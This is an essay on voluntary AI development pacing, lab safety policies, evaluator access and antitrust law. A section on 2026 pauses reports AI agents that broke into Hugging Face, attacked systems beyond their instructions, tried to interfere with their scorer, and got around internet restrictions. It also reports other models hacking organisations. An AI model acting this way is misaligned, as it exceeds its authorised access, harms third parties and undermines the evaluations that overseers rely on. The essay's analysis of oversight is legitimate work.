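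In the example at a hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives the value of racing in secret as 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L), where L is the lag. With no lag this is 0.345, less than the 0.400 that pacing is worth, so neither firm defects. If the lag is longer than about 0.61 units of time, each firm would do better to race in secret.

A state could shorten the lag through inspection or penalize the firm that races. The table gives the longest lag at which firms would keep pacing without a law, and the expected penalty that would deter a firm from racing even if its rival never responded. Both are calculated from the paper's formula, and penalties are in the same units as the values above.

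| Hazard | Longest lag without a law | Expected penalty needed without retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Pacing fails at any lag | 0.156 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.076 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.017 |

Inspection can therefore partly replace coercion. At a hazard of 0.9, rivals who quickly see each other's progress will pace without a penalty. If they can't see each other's progress, a penalty worth about 4 percent of the value of pacing is enough, as long as the state can discover the defection. At a hazard of 0.3, even instant inspection would not make the firms pace, and the penalty has to be about nine times as large. The two economists suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR, an organization that tests frontier models, could reveal internal progress before deployment. A firm may welcome these evaluators even when they restrict it, because its openness makes its rival more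 willing to pace.

The example shows how a longer lag undermines pacing, but the lags in the table don't convert into months, so they can't be used to decide how often inspectors should visit. For a firm that discounts profits at 10 percent a year, one unit of time in the example would last thirty years, and racing together would multiply profits by only 2.7 in that time. AI companies hope for far faster growth.

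Faster inspection also doesn't end a race already under way. In the version with hidden progress, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so firms that expect each other to race would keep racing even with evaluators on site. They need a reason to switch to pacing together, such as a public start date they all believe in. A temporary law could provide that reason, and in the middle range the firms might keep pacing after it expired.

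In the companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh study a harsher case, where a firm that stops can never restart and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. In one of their examples, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. If the average delay is shorter, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, although each would still prefer the other to stop first.

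Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can do harm if the firms barely trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 percent chance of being rational and will otherwise never stop. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, the two can still agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If the average delay falls to 1 unit, each firm prefers to wait until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile again, because a rational rival follows quickly. With these numbers, the problem disappears once each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is above about 12 percent. The problem is a reason to make inspection fast from the beginning, but only a weak reason to avoid inspection.

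A lag that firms can tolerate today may also be too long later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement between two countries, notes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a party that breaks the agreement can advance faster and leave the other less time to respond. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive over the years, and voluntary cooperation ends when one side loses more than it gains by cooperating. The same would apply to firms that kept buying chips while holding back.

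### Changing the assumptions

The two economists assume that everyone knows the hazard and the safety threshold. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A developer might believe it was pacing while its rival saw it as racing, and under a grim trigger this disagreement would start a permanent race. Uncertainty therefore makes private restraint more fragile than the model suggests. A public body could help by setting a common threshold, even if it left enforcement to the firms.

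Safety research in the model also advances steadily, whatever the firms do. Slower safety progress makes pacing harder to sustain because the firms must give up more growth. At a hazard of 0.9, the example firms can no longer pace if g falls below 0.1. Faster progress lowers the cutoffs, to 0.2 and 0.4 when g is 0.8, so even firms facing a hazard of 0.3 could pace. Governments could therefore encourage restraint by paying for safety research, without limiting anyone's speed. This would work less well if safety researchers need to study ever stronger models, since pacing would then slow their work too.

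Having more than two firms would make mutual restraint easier in one way and harder in another. If each extra rival reduced a firm's profits as much as the first one does, a third firm in the example would wipe out the growth that all of them get from racing together, so the threat of a race would be a stronger deterrent. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for why firms eventually stop extends to larger groups, as long as each firm immediately sees what the others do. That condition is harder to meet in a larger group, and a single firm that sees little danger can restart the race.

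The model assumes that no new firms enter, but when established firms pace themselves, newcomers have more time to catch up. A newcomer may do no harm if it also paces itself once it reaches the frontier. But if its investors will accept failure for a small chance of a huge return, it may prefer to keep racing. The established firms can respond only by racing too, which brings back the danger they were trying to avoid. A law could apply to the newcomer as soon as it reached the frontier.

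Finally, the model assumes that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. Executives who also fear for their families or the public would hold back at lower levels of danger than the cutoffs suggest, so the model underestimates how far voluntary restraint could go. It also leaves out the public's losses, so a legislator cannot use it to judge how much restraint is enough.

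## How well has voluntary restraint held?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every AI developer to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow. Companies have since written their own safety policies, and in 2026 several stopped or delayed some of their work. Their record is a rough test of the claim that promises fail under competition, though much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

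### Promises with an exit

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels, and commits the company to withholding a model until the required safeguards are in place. Other leading developers followed with similar policies. The first version also promised to define level 4 by the time Anthropic reached level 3. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. The original promise had also covered "warning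 sign evaluations", which the newer policy lacked.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed a bigger promise, Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, also allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

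Both companies therefore treat competition as a reason to do less, which fairly directly supports the premise. Neither has to break its word to do so, since a company can rewrite its own policy or use an exit clause already in it. Some revisions may simply reflect what the company has learned since 2023. A conditional promise is also sensible in an assurance game, because rivals can exploit an unconditional one. But with conditions of this kind, one careless developer can release all the others from their promises.

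Someone also has to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the RSP's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, which no outsider can overrule.

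In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that if systems existed to verify compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead points out that a market leader was publicly offering to halt development of its most lucrative products, but warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse. Anthropic can indeed continue development without breaking its promise as long as any other frontier developer does. But a government could test the promise by supplying the verification and getting the other developers to stop.

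### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. They also attacked systems outside their instructions and tried to interfere with the system scoring them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its system was responsible. According to Amodei, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

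Other developers then found similar faults. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta reported a break-in by its Muse model in August. Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A promise to report incidents is less useful to the public when disclosure depends on a journalist's questions.

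In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It set no date for resuming, saying only that it first wanted to be confident in additional safeguards. By 28 September it had also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers worried about unauthorized behaviour. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put OpenAI's total slowdown that autumn at around six weeks, which is an outsider's guess. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer.

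Outsiders know little about what these pauses cost. The clearest sign is that Sam Altman gave up on listing OpenAI's shares in 2026. Berkowitz reports that Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

Rivals kept releasing models while GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei and Demis Hassabis had both endorsed pacing in September, but neither had promised to wait for a competitor that ran into difficulty.

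OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence of restraint for the sake of others, because a company has its own reasons to hold back a faulty product. They do count against the crudest version of the premise, in which competition always wins, because OpenAI could have shipped a model that its researchers distrusted and chose not to. But they don't show whether a company would hold back a model that behaves well and would sell well, but would speed up a dangerous race.

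### Delays without an accident

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If he is right, a leading company gave up a substantial advantage without a law requiring it to. But the estimate is his own, and he made it while defending the company's record.

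The other decision became public on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had prompted it. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights (its trained parameters) and better alignment (behaviour that matches human intentions). Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him.

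At the same time, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to security, safeguards and alignment, in addition to the dozens it had already moved, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that these employees came from the teams that push the frontier forward. The company also held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse more reliably.

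Anthropic may be describing its ordinary schedule as restraint. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. The known dates are consistent with that suspicion but don't prove it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The best evidence that the delay is real, also from Tech Trenches, is that Anthropic told investors about it in a prospectus filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

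It is clearer that Anthropic delayed than why. Stolen weights would give a rival or a foreign state Anthropic's most valuable product for nothing, so a purely selfish company would also pay to protect them. Better alignment helps customers as well as the public. Anthropic may sincerely want better security and alignment for the public's sake, but a self-interested company could have delayed too.

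The delay also did Anthropic no obvious harm. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't reliably measure investors' opinion of the delay. It at least suggests that they didn't see six weeks as a serious loss.

Six weeks is also short relative to Anthropic's recent acceleration. Researchers from METR studied the company for eleven weeks and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 87 weeks' worth of progress in a year, measured at the old pace. To return to the old pace, it would have to stop work for about 25 weeks of every year, or between 17 and 33 weeks across METR's range of uncertainty. Anthropic delayed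 only one stage of work on one model. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can be long enough for a company to lose first place and still be too short to slow the industry noticeably.

Holding back a release may not slow development. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's September essay, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models were contributing to the speed-up inside the company. A developer could therefore appear restrained by delaying every product for months while it kept racing internally.

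Anthropic does have one rule against this. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and the company itself decides what counts as safety work. In the same essay, Amodei asks Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on everyone, at least four times as long as Anthropic accepts alone. We would expect this gap if the collective-action argument is right, because a company gives up much less by waiting a long time when its rivals have to wait too. We would also expect it if the company were insincere, since it gives up nothing by asking for a law until Congress passes one.

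### Evaluators inside the companies

Competition sometimes spreads safety commitments instead of eroding them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. As thezvi notes, recruits may exaggerate to please a new employer. Still, other developers did copy Anthropic's RSP, and Altman promised to match its embedded evaluators the same day Amodei announced them. Recruiting pressure should work best for practices that attract staff without slowing the company much.

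Amodei's September essay called for evaluators to have employee-like access and to be free to publish their main conclusions without editorial control. A month later, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on, according to the same story, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

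Anthropic published the resulting terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The six may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

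thezvi praises the original commitment but judges that the developers have not delivered full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to hide. On paper the shortfall at Anthropic is modest. An evaluator can check most safety procedures without knowing a model's architecture, though a new design that speeds up development would be harder to spot. A deeper weakness is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A company that dislikes a report could pick someone else next time, and every evaluator knows it.

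In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said the review began before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, so it doesn't show how much the six embedded researchers will be able to publish.

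Redactions were less of a problem in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redactions mattered to its conclusions. The most likely reason for the difference is the subject matter. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, while the later review examined how fast one company was advancing and why, which is what its rivals most want to know. Voluntary openness therefore seems weakest on the speed of progress, where it matters most for mutual restraint. Rivals who trust METR can still rely on its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

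### The White House Accord and those who stayed out

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promise internal controls, a board committee to oversee them, and outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The other companies can complain if one of them dismisses its auditor, but nobody can fine that company.

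The Accord's main achievement is bringing in companies that don't want to slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Trump both disagreed with Amodei's call for pacing, yet both signed on to outside scrutiny. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a signatory is willing to slow down.

Meta signed as well, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not among the company heads who endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September. Three days later he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position amounts to letting each developer judge its own models. That is reasonable if the danger lies in faults that a careful developer can find and fix, but it does not help if the danger comes from the overall speed of the race, because when one developer delays, another can move ahead.

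### Why 2026 may be a poor guide to the next few years

The promises and pauses of 2026 are too recent to show how companies behave when restraint keeps costing them money. Most of the delays lasted weeks. Anthropic, which made the most visible ones, was among the leading developers and was about to sell shares or had just sold them. A company that had fallen behind might behave differently.

The incentives for restraint are also changing. METR found that human researchers still direct Anthropic's work but that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. It saw no major bottleneck to further acceleration. If AI takes over more of the research, a six-week lead could become much more valuable, and companies could gain more by breaking their promises. The danger would probably grow too, which might make company heads more cautious. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows which effect will be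 stronger.

Anthropic also has public shareholders now. It warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, so they should not be surprised if that happens. But they have not yet seen customers leave for a faster rival because management chose to delay.

The January deadline is an early chance to learn more. If Anthropic extended the delay while Google kept releasing stronger models and taking Anthropic's customers, and if METR could confirm the reasons for the extension, that would be better evidence against the premise than anything in 2026. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will learn much less, because Anthropic alone decides whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin.

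## Does antitrust law stop the firms from agreeing among themselves?

Every developer that paused or delayed its work in 2026 made that decision by itself, which American antitrust law allows. Rivals that agree to slow down together take a legal risk, because their customers then get slower progress from all of them at once and can sue. Supporters of a binding law argue that, because of this risk, the state has to impose the agreement that companies cannot safely make themselves. But antitrust law is much more lenient towards some kinds of cooperation on AI safety than others, and where it does block cooperation, Congress could permit it without forcing any company to take part.

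### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes, and customers who lost money can sue for three times their loss.

A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement, which need not be formal. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as addressees and demanding the same restrictions from each. The distributors went along, and the Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan. Acting alike is not enough, as the Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), because rivals often react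 to the same events in the same way. If Google delays a model and OpenAI notices and delays one too, Section 1 doesn't apply unless they have made some commitment to each other. The restraint that Fudenberg and Koh model, in which each firm limits its pace because it expects the other to retaliate, could therefore be legal as long as the firms never agree on it. But they would have to find the right speed without discussing it, which is hard when they disagree about what is safe.

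Courts usually judge an agreement under the rule of reason, which weighs its harm to competition against its benefits. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, market division, bid rigging and limits on output.

The same promise can fall under either legal test, depending on its context. Lawyers call a restraint ancillary if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, and naked if it stands alone. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* argues that arrangements such as product swaps, in which one company sells a competitor's product so that customers can get it, deserve the rule of reason. Two AI developers that build a joint test of hacking skills could similarly agree not to train their models on its questions, because training on them would make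 the test useless. A promise to stop training larger models would be hard to defend this way, because the developers could build the test without it.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement among competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was harmful in their profession. They would have had to ask Congress for an exception.

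Companies can still argue that an agreement improves the product for buyers, since safety is part of a product's quality. But the case for pacing rests largely on harm to people who may never buy the developers' products. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubts that courts may weigh benefits to such people against a loss of competition, and worries that companies would soon cite many other social goals to justify their agreements. Felstead thinks a court might view pauses triggered by a monitored safety test more favorably, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders.

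### Four agreements in order of legal risk

Of the agreements that developers might want, sharing incident reports carries the least antitrust risk. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, they had good reason to tell each other which vulnerability the agents had used and how to detect a similar break-in. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or strategic plans. An incident report could fall outside the statement if it revealed how capable an unreleased model was or when the company meant to launch it.

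A common test standard carries more risk, because the companies that write it can use it against a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from the plastic maker's lawsuit. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that AI poses the same danger, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. Courts would probably still apply the rule of reason to an honest standard. Developers could lower the risk by letting smaller companies take part and letting each company decide how to respond to its own results.

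An agreement to delay releases removes that freedom. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until investigators have dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but if they all sign a formal agreement, a court could treat it as a naked limit on output. In a middle version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.

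The measures that make a pause credible also make it easier to attack in court. To trust each other to pause, companies need a firm commitment, notice of each other's test results, inspection, and consequences for anyone who breaks the deal. Felstead points out that these measures prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be safer legally, but a company would be foolish to give up its lead because of one.

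The riskiest agreement is a cap on the pace of training. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei suggested coordinated limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Each would directly restrict how fast rivals improve their competing products. The law firm thinks a court would look much more favourably on companies that jointly invested in safety research but set their own development timelines.

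There is one close precedent in American law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American car makers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies accepted a court order without a trial, so no judge ruled on whether an agreement to slow a technology's development is illegal per se.

### The European car makers

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group about €875 million for restricting competition in cleaning diesel emissions. The two companies and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that neutralizes harmful exhaust gases. They had also assured one another that they would not clean emissions better than the law required, although the technology was available. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel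 solely for restricting technical development, so it cut the fines by 20 percent.

The Commission accepted some of the car makers' cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank. The companies broke the law when they agreed to limit how well each of them would perform. The same rule would apply to an AI pact if companies agreed on a safety standard and also agreed not to exceed it. A cap on capabilities has the opposite purpose, to protect outsiders, but it would also restrict technical development and so invite the same charge.

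European law gives the companies somewhat more room to argue that the benefits justify the restriction. Article 101 of the EU treaty exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, wider social benefits can count if the people who gain substantially overlap with the customers affected by the restriction. That could help AI developers, because a disaster that threatened everyone would threaten their customers too. But they would need evidence that the agreement reduced the danger, and an agreement among all the leading developers might leave too little competition to qualify. Even with an American waiver, a developer that sells worldwide would still need protection in Europe.

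### What protection companies can get now

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of it in time owe only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose a lawsuit. This helps developers that want to build safety tests or study alignment together. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction protects confidential information. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a cap on how fast each member trains its own models.

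Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Either would be useful for incident reports and test standards, but the protection depends on who is in charge. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, told Semafor that his team monitored information-sharing among AI companies (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division. By September Stanley Woodward was running it. A business review letter also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

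General guidance has the same weakness, and the government withdrew its main guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies had last issued them in 2000 and were revising them in July 2026. aicentral reports that the research group ICLE asked for a safe zone covering joint research by companies with up to 25 percent of the market. The leading AI developers together would almost certainly exceed that share, so the zone would protect small collaborations but not one among the leading developers, which matters most for pacing.

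Asking the government for a law is legally much safer than making a private deal. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), railways had campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint lobbying, even by companies that want to damage their competitors. AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to cap everyone's training, but they cannot jointly slow down to pressure Congress. In 1990, the Court ruled against a group of lawyers who had together refused to represent poor defendants until Washington, D.C., raised their pay.

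This difference gives companies a legal reason to prefer a government mandate to a deal among themselves, however they feel about coercion. A joint request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that a voluntary agreement would fail, because the companies may be asking for a law simply because their lawyers have told them that asking is legal.

The Sherman Act also doesn't apply to restraints that an American state imposes. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed California to limit the sale of raisins to support their price. A private agreement can also be immune if a state clearly authorizes it and officials actively supervise it. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, could in principle authorize a pacing agreement. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that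 had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price argued that federal officials knew of their scheme. The Court answered that tacit approval conferred no immunity.

Only Congress can create a new federal antitrust exemption, but it has already written one procedure that might help. Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the President can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The government used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it for AI would require an administration that wanted developers to slow down.

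### The waiver dispute of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements. He added in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* that the company could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver for such talks.

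Amodei and Altman disagreed less than it seemed if Altman meant only talks about safety, which are often legal. Such talks fall far short of an agreement to cap training, but the companies' requests seem to have grown. In October, Law360 reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

Officials in Washington responded coolly. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said a request for both regulation and an antitrust exemption made him highly suspicious, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion. Woodward thought existing law allowed enough room for safety work and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. He also said the Justice Department was considering new guidance. Experts consulted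 by the Chamber of Commerce were still asking for that guidance in mid-November.

David Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Antitrust law allows each company to do that alone, but the dare doesn't help a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that it asks for triple damages and an order to stop. The subscribers want to represent paying customers across the country, who they say will get less for their money.

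The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as the acceptance. It also cites his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating and understood the legal risk. Stan notes that it doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

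*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, because a public invitation followed by several prompt acceptances looks a little like the letter to the film distributors in that case. But the distributors had specific terms to accept, while the September endorsements set no speed or date, and Anthropic and Google released new models in the following two months. The companies can plausibly reply that they were expressing an opinion or calling for government action. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged slowdown made their subscriptions worth less, although the models they pay for kept improving.

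The court has so far dealt with a preliminary dispute. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let the company separate. That refusal doesn't show whether the judge thinks the companies made an illegal agreement.

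The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves to slow down, not to slowing down itself. Their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their position is close to the case for binding law, though winning the lawsuit would not oblige Congress to pass such a law.

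### What the lawyers disagree about

Several experienced enforcers say the companies need no exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, says existing laws deal with dangerous products. Miller likewise points to several existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection. These arguments are convincing for incident reports and common tests, but much less so for a cap on training. According to Mondaq's reading of his remarks, Kanter himself might regard such a cap as cartel-like.

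Felstead worries more about the lawsuits than about the final verdict. Even if a company would win, its lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and claims by states that federal officials cannot restrain. *Buist* makes this fear more reasonable, since some social media endorsements prompted a lawsuit within a week. Companies dropping useful safety work because of the suit would be a stronger sign of harm. According to Lehane, OpenAI had been cooperating for weeks without waiting for legal cover.

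Critics of an antitrust waiver think it would license a cartel. Hanley and Rao call the companies' request "a ruse" in the *Washington Monthly*, and in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) they propose their own structure for safety talks. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and regulators. Ownership ties add to the concern. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic, according to aicentral, and both investors also sell their own AI services.

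A cap on training could raise developers' profits even if nobody mentioned prices. Training is one of a developer's largest expenses, so a company that spends less on it while charging the same subscription earns more. Customers would lose the benefits of competition even if the companies were sincere. Congress could limit the damage by publishing the terms, banning any discussion of prices and making the waiver expire. It could also require companies to spend the savings on safety research, so that they would not profit from a slowdown.

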